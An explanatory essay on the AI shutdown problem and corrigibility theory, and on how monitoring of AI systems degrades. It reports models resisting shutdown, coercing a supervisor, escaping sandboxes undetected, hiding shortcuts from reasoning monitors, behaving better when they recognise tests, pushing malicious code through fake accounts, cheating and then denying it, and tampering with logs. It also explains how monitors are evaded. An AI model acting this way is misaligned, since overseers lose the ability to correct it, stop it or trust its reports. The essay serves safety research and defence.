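Suppose an office agent has to book 50 hotel rooms by Friday and finds out that its owner may switch it off on Wednesday. If the owner does, the agent won't finish, so staying on raises its chance of success. Nobody needs to have given it an instinct for survival. The same reasoning applies to an agent that sorts mail or searches for a cancer drug. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed it up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the same intermediate step helps agents with very different goals. (Words such as "goal" and "prefer" describe which actions a system chooses here, and don't imply that it has feelings.)

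The argument covers correction as well as shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that maximises some measure of success, $U$. If its programmers replace $U$ with another measure, the agent will do worse on $U$ in future, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This is true even if it understands that the programmers always meant to give it the other measure. A refund agent that maximises ratings might correctly predict that its owner would object to the refunds, and could respond by hiding them.

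But a system that has a reason to avoid shutdown may not act on it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of a pet dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thorstad points out that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that staying on may help with one while damaging another. A request to stop is also evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thorstad is mainly concerned with systems about to cause an existential catastrophe, which would also ruin most of the goals such a system might have.

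In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to make the argument mathematical for situations an agent never met in training. If a reward function fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. Under this second function, a sufficiently patient agent avoids shutdown. When there are many such states, the agent avoids shutdown under most of the possible functions.

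The weak step is to treat all these functions as equally likely, because training on some situations affects behaviour in others. In Thorstad's example, a model that has learned to leave other people's garden snakes alone will probably leave an albino snake alone too, even if it has never encountered one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, namely that what happens under most possible goals is little guide to how a particular agent will behave. The theory therefore gives developers a good reason to test for resistance, but no way to predict how often they will find it.

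### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. It must let its programmers change it or switch it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair safety mechanisms that break, or at least report the fault. When it builds new subsystems or modifies itself, it must preserve people's ability to correct it.

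They doubt that penalties for behavior such as deception or blocking the off switch would be enough. An agent that gains from deceiving its programmers would still search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They would rather build a system that has no reason to search for such methods.

Even with a single shutdown button, it is hard to design an agent that has no incentive to prevent or cause a press. Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 to it, and shutting down when somebody presses the button is worth 3. The agent then gains by preventing the press. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a value of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the value the agent expects from its work keeps changing.

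A method called utility indifference deals with this by continually adjusting the value of shutdown to match what the agent expects to achieve if the button isn't pressed. Soares and colleagues found that it creates an odd new incentive to have the button pressed when things go badly. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could also build a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The device doesn't change the coin's odds, but the button now stays unpressed only after heads. The agent therefore expects 10 if the button isn't pressed, and the method sets the value of shutdown to 10 too. Building the device is then worth 10 to the agent, twice as much as watching.

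### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a different approach, in which the machine is unsure what people want. Its robot aims to benefit a human but doesn't know how much a particular action is worth to her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action has a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ on average. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because her decision gives it information it lacks.

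Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with a chance of $e$. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 only when $e$ is below 0.4. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the fewer mistakes she can make before it does better by ignoring her.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a faultless human | Waiting pays if she errs less often than |
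| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

In this example, the robot waits only if the human would make mistakes less often than the robot would by acting. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never makes mistakes, and does worse by waiting if the human might be wrong. Sometimes a robot is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

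But the robot's decision depends on its confidence, which may be unjustified. A refund agent that had become 99% sure its refunds were good would ignore any owner who was wrong more than 1% of the time, even if the refunds were bad and the owner needed to stop it. The game therefore supports designing machines that remain unsure what people want, but a machine that learns from experience will tend to become more certain.

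Uncertainty also fails to make a machine accept correction if the mistake lies in how it learns what people want. Soares and colleagues imagine a system designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and willing to learn which, but still resist being switched off before it could drug them.

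### A human who sees less than the machine

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and finds that even a robot with exactly the same aims as a perfectly rational human may do better by sometimes bypassing her.

In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works properly on one of the two versions, also equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. The table shows what running the code is worth. Not running it is worth 0.

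| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code the assistant has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant can do better by asking only about code for 2.0 and running code for 1.0 without asking, since the worst result of running it is a harmless failure. This is the best policy, worth 1.75, and it bypasses the user half of the time.

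If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would allow only the matching combinations. The average would rise to 2, and the assistant would have no reason to bypass her. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed. But they also found cases in which the best policy is for the machine to defer less often when the human has somewhat more information, or when limited communication is allowed. Real systems will usually be limited in what they can communicate, because an agent that has read a million records can't pass them all to its supervisor. The model covers only a single decision and assumes that asking takes no time or effort. If asking took time, the machine would have another reason to act without asking.

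### What a machine learns from interruptions

A machine can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without reasoning about its off switch. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside, which matters more. But it rains half of the time, and people then shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Outside work therefore earns at most 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its owners only meant to keep it dry.

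Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table $Q$ of how good each action is in each situation. After an action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, they move the table's estimate towards one of these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

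Here $\gamma$ makes later rewards count a little less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, whatever the robot does next, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's own choice. When people stop the robot outside, Q-learning still bases its estimate for being outside on the best action the robot could have taken there, which is to carry a box. Sarsa counts the forced stop, so its estimate for going outside falls. Orseau and Armstrong therefore call Q-learning safely interruptible, meaning that it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the robot again. The proof requires the robot to keep exploring every option, so people can't interrupt it every time from the start. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to use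 the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one people forced on it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the theory in a simple grid where an agent's route passed a point that stopped it half the time. A longer route included a button that disabled the interruption. The agent A2C, which like Sarsa learns from what it actually does, learned to use the button, but Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, did not.

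The result reversed in a test of self-modification. An agent could collect a small extra reward by drinking whisky, but it would then move at random 90% of the time, making a much larger reward hard to reach. Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version using Sarsa's rule learned to avoid it. Q-learning estimates future reward as if the agent will always choose well afterwards, so it ignores interruptions but also ignores damage to the agent's later behaviour. A self-modifying system needs to ignore interruptions and take account of that damage, and neither rule did both in these tests.

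It is also unclear how far the proof extends to modern language models. Developers first train these models to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning, mostly with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model's choices directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. A language model can also learn about off switches from text, without ever being interrupted.

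### Thornley's incomplete preferences

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for less than full corrigibility. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise do its work well. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often fail to do this. If such an agent prefers that nobody press the button, it will try to prevent the press. An agent patient enough to be useful will even accept worse results now to influence whether someone presses the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice. A safe design must therefore violate at least one of the conditions.

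Thornley's later proposal leaves the agent's preferences incomplete. Somebody may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none after the law firm adds $1,000 to the salary. Somebody exactly indifferent between the two would prefer law if it paid even one dollar more. Thornley wants an agent to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. The booking agent would prefer 50 rooms to 40 if both plans ended on Wednesday. But it would have no preference between plans ending on Wednesday and Friday, however many rooms each produced, so it would have no reason to put effort into reaching Friday.

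Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in a game played on small grids. The agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for making each possible game length equally likely. They came close to the maximum score on both measures.

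Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin before the game ends, or 10 if it first presses the button. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 10, while one trained by the new method presses it half the time and averages 5.5. Even if the longer game offered 1,000 coins, the new agent would still press the button only half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

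Part of this loss is deliberate, because Thornley wants to avoid agents that delay their own shutdown to collect more coins. But some jobs require an agent to keep running. A hospital robot should recharge its battery to finish the night shift, and a robot with no preference between a short shift and a long one might not do so. The trained agents also delayed the end of the game half of the time, which is too often for a reliable off switch. In real use, though, resisting a stop would usually take some effort, and an agent with no preference about how long it runs would have no reason to make it. Experiments on small grids can't show whether this holds for a language model with many tools.

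### A system that aims to be shut down

Another proposal, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), is to give a system shutdown as its only final goal. People remove the obstacles to shutdown once the system has done useful work. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops this idea with a system whose main goal is shutdown and which pursues its ordinary work, as a second goal, only if it can't get itself shut down.

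Conitzer places the system inside two barriers, with a simple off switch between them, and makes shutting down the system's main goal. The inner barrier is just strong enough that people would worry if the system got through it, and the outer barrier is as strong as possible. A system that becomes dangerously capable should then reach the switch and use it before it can do harm. A weak system can't reach the switch, so it does its ordinary work. For example, developers could set up a public website that triggers a shutdown as soon as the system visits it. If the system gained unrestricted web access, it could achieve its main goal immediately and would have no need to do anything else there.

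Soares and colleagues had already warned that a system with such a goal might behave badly so that people would switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is fairly safe, since people can switch the system off and design the next version better. They also suggest making misbehaviour a poor route to shutdown, for instance by slowing the system so much before shutdown that it can't hurry the process. This works if the misbehaviour is something like producing disturbing pictures, but it is much less reassuring if the quickest way to alarm people is to attack a hospital.

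Conitzer lists further problems. The system might change the world to make its shutdown more certain, or choose a destructive way to shut down. People could come to depend on a system that works well for years and then finds its way to the switch. To prove that the design prevents dangerous AI, Conitzer has to assume that:

- every dangerous ability comes after a lesser one that is enough to get through the inner barrier
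- developers test a system at that intermediate level before building a stronger one
- the system uses the switch immediately
- developers then stop building stronger systems

The last assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. OpenAI, for example, strengthened its barriers and resumed training after the September 2026 escape. Conitzer accepts that this can be sensible if developers first learn enough from the event. But developers who strengthen the inner barrier after every shutdown will eventually have a dangerous system that can't reach its switch.

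Such a system would also not be fully corrigible, because people could stop it but might have trouble changing it. Goldstein and Robinson concede that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since losing that goal would make it less likely to shut down.

### Shutdown experiments with language models

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, began testing whether existing language models accept shutdown. Thorstad reviews the fuller results that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model was told that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

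The researchers had told these models to solve the problems but hadn't told them to accept the shutdown, so a model could treat it as an obstacle to the task, like a broken link. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Explaining that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Telling the model that this instruction took priority over all others lowered the rate to 2%.

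Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the models had faced unclear instructions. They tested three leading models with the strengthened instruction, adding that to comply, the models should keep requesting problems even though this would trigger the shutdown. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they gave the models a reason for the shutdown, that a more capable system would replace them after they had been wiped. A model with a strong drive to preserve itself should then have resisted more, so the result supports the view that the models were mainly trying to finish their task.

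That explanation is only partly reassuring, because resisting shutdown to finish a task is also a case of instrumental convergence. Operators may also not have time in an emergency to find the right wording. Even a 2% rate of resistance would leave about 10 of an agent's 500 copies running. The experiments are an equally good reason to put clear shutdown rules in every agent's instructions beforehand and to have a way to stop it that works without its cooperation.

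Thorstad thinks the results provide little evidence about catastrophes. They come from one kind of task, in which carrying on did no serious harm, and after the first clear instruction most of the remaining resistance came from one model. In a separate 2025 test by Anthropic, Claude 4 tried to coerce a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down, so resistance is not limited to mathematics problems. That scenario was also artificial, and models sometimes recognise tests and change their behaviour. All of these models are more than a year old, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

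### Whether the trait survives self-modification

A shutdown test shows only how a system behaves at the time of the test. A self-modifying system may behave differently after later updates, and it may build a successor that has never been tested.

There are some reasons to expect corrigibility to last. Agents have a reason to preserve their goals, including accepting correction if that is one of their goals. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI building another AI faces much the same problem as its own developers did. It can't be sure that its successor will learn the right goal, so it has a reason to choose a safe kind of design. They expect a shutdown-seeking system to build shutdown-seeking successors.

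A very capable agent might also decide to accept correction because keeping people's trust helps it work with them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises this possibility but leaves open whether it differs from assuming that the agent has good values. An agent that accepts correction only because it needs people's trust could stop once it no longer needs that trust.

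*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to rewrite a goal so that an agent accepts updates and builds only agents that accept them too, as do any agents those agents build. It proves that this does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. But the proof uses a simplified model in which the actions that would create a successor that rejects updates are already known. In practice, an agent that writes a new script may not know how the script will affect a later version's behaviour. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that, for agents that create further agents, the chance of breaking any of the safety requirements stays below a limit. That limit depends on how accurately the system has learned its values and how well it plans, so a developer would have to know the size of the errors in both to know how much protection the guarantee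 gives.

Soares and colleagues prove that an agent can obey its own off switch perfectly and still have no reason to give one to anything it builds. Suppose an agent designed by the indifference method writes software to control the cranes on a building site, and adding a stop command would take an extra minute. The method makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press its off switch, so it gains nothing from a stop command and leaves it out. If someone then pressed the agent's off switch, the agent would shut down but the cranes would keep moving.

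A system can also lose the trait without any such calculation. The coding agent that became less likely to refuse malicious requests had only saved notes about fixing bugs. An agent could likewise become less willing to stop if it keeps getting good feedback for finishing tasks despite interruptions. This seems the more likely danger for today's agents. The arguments that corrigibility will last mostly concern agents that look ahead and protect a well-defined goal, but an agent that saves a lesson after each task may never consider how the lesson will affect its willingness to stop.

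Small risks also add up over many updates. If each update has a 99% chance of preserving the trait and nobody checks or repairs it, the trait has a 67% chance of surviving 40 weekly updates and a 37% chance of surviving 100. To have a 95% chance of surviving 100 updates, it would need a 99.95% chance of surviving each one.

Successors are often larger models, and *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger language models were more opposed to having their values changed. The researchers inferred this from the models' preferences between described outcomes, including some in which the models' own preferences had reversed. This is weaker evidence than a shutdown test, because a model that objects to a described change might still accept it in practice. But it is a reason not to assume that a larger successor will be as easy to correct as the model that helped build it.

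Developers can check for this loss directly by adding shutdown and correction tests to the set that every update must pass, and by running the full set on any successor, whatever its predecessor scored. They should vary the wording and include cases where stopping leaves a task unfinished, since both mattered in Palisade's experiments.

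## Keeping monitoring reliable as systems grow more capable

Monitors go out of date much as shutdown tests do. Engineers measure a monitor's recall on one version of a system, and an update to the system can make that figure wrong even if the monitor stays the same. When this happens, the system's monitorability has changed. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

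Counting alarms will not reveal a loss of monitorability. The first monitor in the earlier example caught 8 of the 10 bad sessions in a week. Suppose after an update the agents misbehave in 16 sessions, some of them in ways the engineers had never seen, and recall falls to 50%. The monitor still raises 8 true alarms, so the weekly chart looks the same, but the number of bad sessions the monitor misses has risen from 2 to 8.

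Sometimes a monitor only looks for old behaviour. A shop might count its agent's refunds while the agent learns to give store credit instead. Once someone notices, the shop can fix this by counting store credit too. A monitor is harder to fix when the evidence it relies on gets worse. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes oversight as a chain that runs from a model's internal computation to its written reasoning to the monitor, and for agents the chain also includes their actions. A monitor that reads the written reasoning correctly can still miss a plan that the model never wrote down.

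### Google's training accident

In October 2026, Google reported that training had made a model's written reasoning less informative. The company had meant to penalise shortcuts, but it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts are ways of getting a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that works only on the test's examples.

Suppose a passing answer earns 10 points, and the scoring program deducts 5 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while a shortcut always passes.

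| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works honestly | 6 | 6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 10 | 5 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 10 | 10 |

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model gains by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning only because of the penalty, which makes the unmentioned shortcut the highest-scoring option. Training then reinforces the shortcuts that happened to come with less revealing reasoning, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. If the program had instead found shortcuts by inspecting the answers, they would have scored 5 whether or not the reasoning mentioned them, and honest work would have scored best.

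According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during Google's run, but features of its answers that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging by the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

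In a comparable run where the scoring program had no access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. The change was in the direction the mechanism predicts, but the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and a larger model or longer training might give quite different percentages.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz states the more general rule that a developer should train a model on its output and never on the signal people use to detect misbehaviour. Under this rule, shortcuts that show up only in the reasoning go unpenalised, so the developer needs stricter checks of the answers to discourage them.

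Developers who agree with the rule can still break it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several accidents of the same kind at another company. It warns that if a model's reasoning is misleading, developers could mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an honest error. A later model that learns to reason from an affected model's text could also learn to reason misleadingly. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on reading its models' reasoning when it argues that they are safe, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority.

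### Reasoning that a model does not write down

A chain of thought can also become less informative without any accident. A weak model has to write out the steps of a hard problem, but a stronger one can do more of them internally. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. By December, AISI had found in its own tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

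Ifeng's *AI Learns "Mental Arithmetic" and Can Evade Monitoring?* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested before. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the tasks Astra can complete half of the time without written reasoning would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Existing tests have too few long tasks for a precise estimate, so it gives a possible range of 8 minutes to an hour.

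The model's design may be part of the reason. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model do part of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If so, the loss results partly from a developer's choice. Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to examine what AI does.

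AISI also asked models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Newer models are not always better at this, however. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test did not exist yet.

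In the institute's third test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer one that AISI calls Derwent. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result reflects what the model can do more than what customers will see. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

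Most of these tests measure what models do when asked to evade a monitor. OpenAI says the same of its own tests of Astra, and adds that the model is less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. It also found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. But according to the company's account of the model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitorability also fell in tests that did not encourage evasion.

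A model can therefore become safer and harder to monitor at the same time. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises this possibility. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 5 sessions where the old one misbehaved in 10, but the monitor's recall falls from 80% to 50%. The number of undetected bad sessions then rises from 2 to 2.5. To keep it at 2 with 50% recall, the new model would have to misbehave in only 4 sessions, 60% fewer than the old one.

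### When a model recognises a test

Developers learn how a model behaves mainly by testing it, and the results are misleading if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. In one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. According to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026), Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

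To judge how wrong a test result is, evaluators need to know more than the 96% figure. They also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use, and how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. Suppose an agent leaks data in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests and 10% of real work, evaluators will measure a leak rate of 1.4%, while the real rate is 4.6%. If it suspected a test equally often in both settings, the two rates would be the same.

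peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the change in behaviour directly by running a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When one added line told it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. On peralice's whole set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next best model, Opus 5.5, but on an ordinary programming task it exploited weak scoring about as much. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it suggests that part of the good score came from recognising the trap.

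Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness inside its models. An investigator with access to the models' internals judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company doesn't report whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct a test score for evaluation awareness without knowing its effect.

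During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and AISI over whether they were better trained or had recognized the test. Repeating the scenario won't settle this unless evaluators can also vary whether the model believes it is being tested.

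Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran simulated versions of the incident. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model that can rationalise treating real people as simulated may also do so outside a test. Good behaviour in an obvious test deserves less weight, since recognising the test may be why the model behaved well.

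### When people stop reading carefully

Most monitoring ends with a person, whose attention can also decline. In the earlier example, fewer than 1% of the first monitor's alarms were true, so a reviewer who closed every alarm unread would be right more than 99% of the time. Nothing in the daily work would correct this habit until a serious failure got through. The staff at Knight Capital had probably learned to ignore automatic emails in a similar way.

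A plausible explanation from the model can make a careful reader dismiss a correct alarm. peralice skimmed the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first concluded that the grader was faulty, because Fable 5.2's account of its work sounded honest. On closer reading, peralice found that the grader was right, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

An employer can measure this by adding known bad cases to the alarms that staff review. Airports do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If staff read 17 real alarms a week, adding three planted ones each week increases their work by less than a fifth and gives about 150 measurements a year. The employer has to remove the planted cases before anyone shuts down a system because of them.

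### Measuring recall again after every update

Engineers can also use planted cases to test the automatic monitors, and should repeat the test after every update. The updated system has to produce at least some of the bad sessions, because replaying old records only shows whether the monitor still works on the old version, not whether the new version leaves less evidence.

Recall measured on a small set of planted cases is imprecise. A monitor with a true recall of 80% will usually catch between 72 and 88 of 100 planted cases, so a result of 75 doesn't prove that recall has declined. With 400 cases, the range narrows to 76% to 84%. A developer that updates every week could run 100 cases each time and add up small declines, as the cumulative sum test does for drift.

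The choice of cases matters more than their number. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that the measured miss rate of one former OpenAI monitor ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending only on how they produced the planted cases. A developer could honestly report either figure, so a miss rate means little unless the developer also explains how it made the cases and why they resemble real misbehaviour. Keeping the method fixed at least lets the developer compare one version with the next.

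Outsiders can repeat some of these measurements. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code and most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning. Public tests may end up in the training data of later models, so developers also need private ones. New tests are also worth running on old models, as the late discovery about Gemini 3.1 Pro shows.

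### Keeping some detectors out of training

A developer can train against a detector without putting it in the training program, by retraining a model until the detector finds nothing. Suppose that retraining removes a model's bad habit in only one attempt out of 20, and that the detector misses 10% of the models that still have it. Out of 200 attempts, 10 would remove the habit and produce a model that passes. The other 190 would leave the habit in place, but 19 of those models would also pass. About two thirds of the models that pass would therefore still have the habit.

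To keep monitoring reliable, a developer needs at least one detector that it uses only for the final check, never to guide training or choose between versions. Each time a model fails that check, the detector becomes less useful, because the team will change the model in response. The developer therefore needs several such detectors, or has to build new ones from time to time.

Self-modifying systems need a further precaution because they learn from whatever they encounter in use. If a shop's monitor blocks a refund and the agent is told that its reasoning mentioned ratings, the agent may save a note to stop mentioning ratings. Google's model learned something similar when a penalty changed its weights, but here a note in memory would be enough. The agent should learn that the refund was wrong and why, but not which words triggered the alarm. Alarm records should also stay out of any files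 the agent learns from.

### Several kinds of signal and a record the system cannot alter

The monitor in AISI's sandbox test saw only actions, and Google's accident affected only the written reasoning. A developer that monitors actions, written reasoning and the numbers inside the model is more likely to keep one useful signal when an update weakens another. This helps less if one change weakens all three, which might happen if a model does more of its work internally and in fewer steps.

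An agent's answer about what it did is a poor signal by itself. When AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Questions can still help if the monitor treats the reply as evidence to check. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the model's reasoning for its replies. A reply that contradicts the agent's actions is also revealing, as it was with Mythos 5.

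Monitoring depends on accurate records, and session records from the Hugging Face attack were falsified. OpenAI later disclosed, in October 2026, that agents had tried to weaken its monitoring of internal work, though Ifeng notes that their reasoning remained transparent in these cases.

One protection is to store the log on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. Each entry can also include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that altering an old entry makes the later codes wrong. An auditor who keeps a copy of the latest code elsewhere can then detect the change. None of this helps if the original entry was false, so the computer that carries out a command should write the entry, rather than the agent's own program.

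### Outside evaluators and the pace of updates

Developers have reasons to believe their monitors work, but outsiders have found faults the developers missed. By late October 2026, outside evaluators had tested OpenAI's monitoring system and found ways agents could have evaded it (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*).

Even preparing for an outside review can reveal incidents that an internal search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 test records for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and reported three. In August, while assembling files for METR, the company found a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

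*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers regularly publish five indicators, including how faithful a model's reasoning is and how well monitors can use that reasoning to detect misbehaviour. Each indicator has already been disclosed by at least one leading developer, so publication is feasible. Because most of these figures come from the developers' own tests, the paper also recommends that evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent body, audit several developers in the same way.

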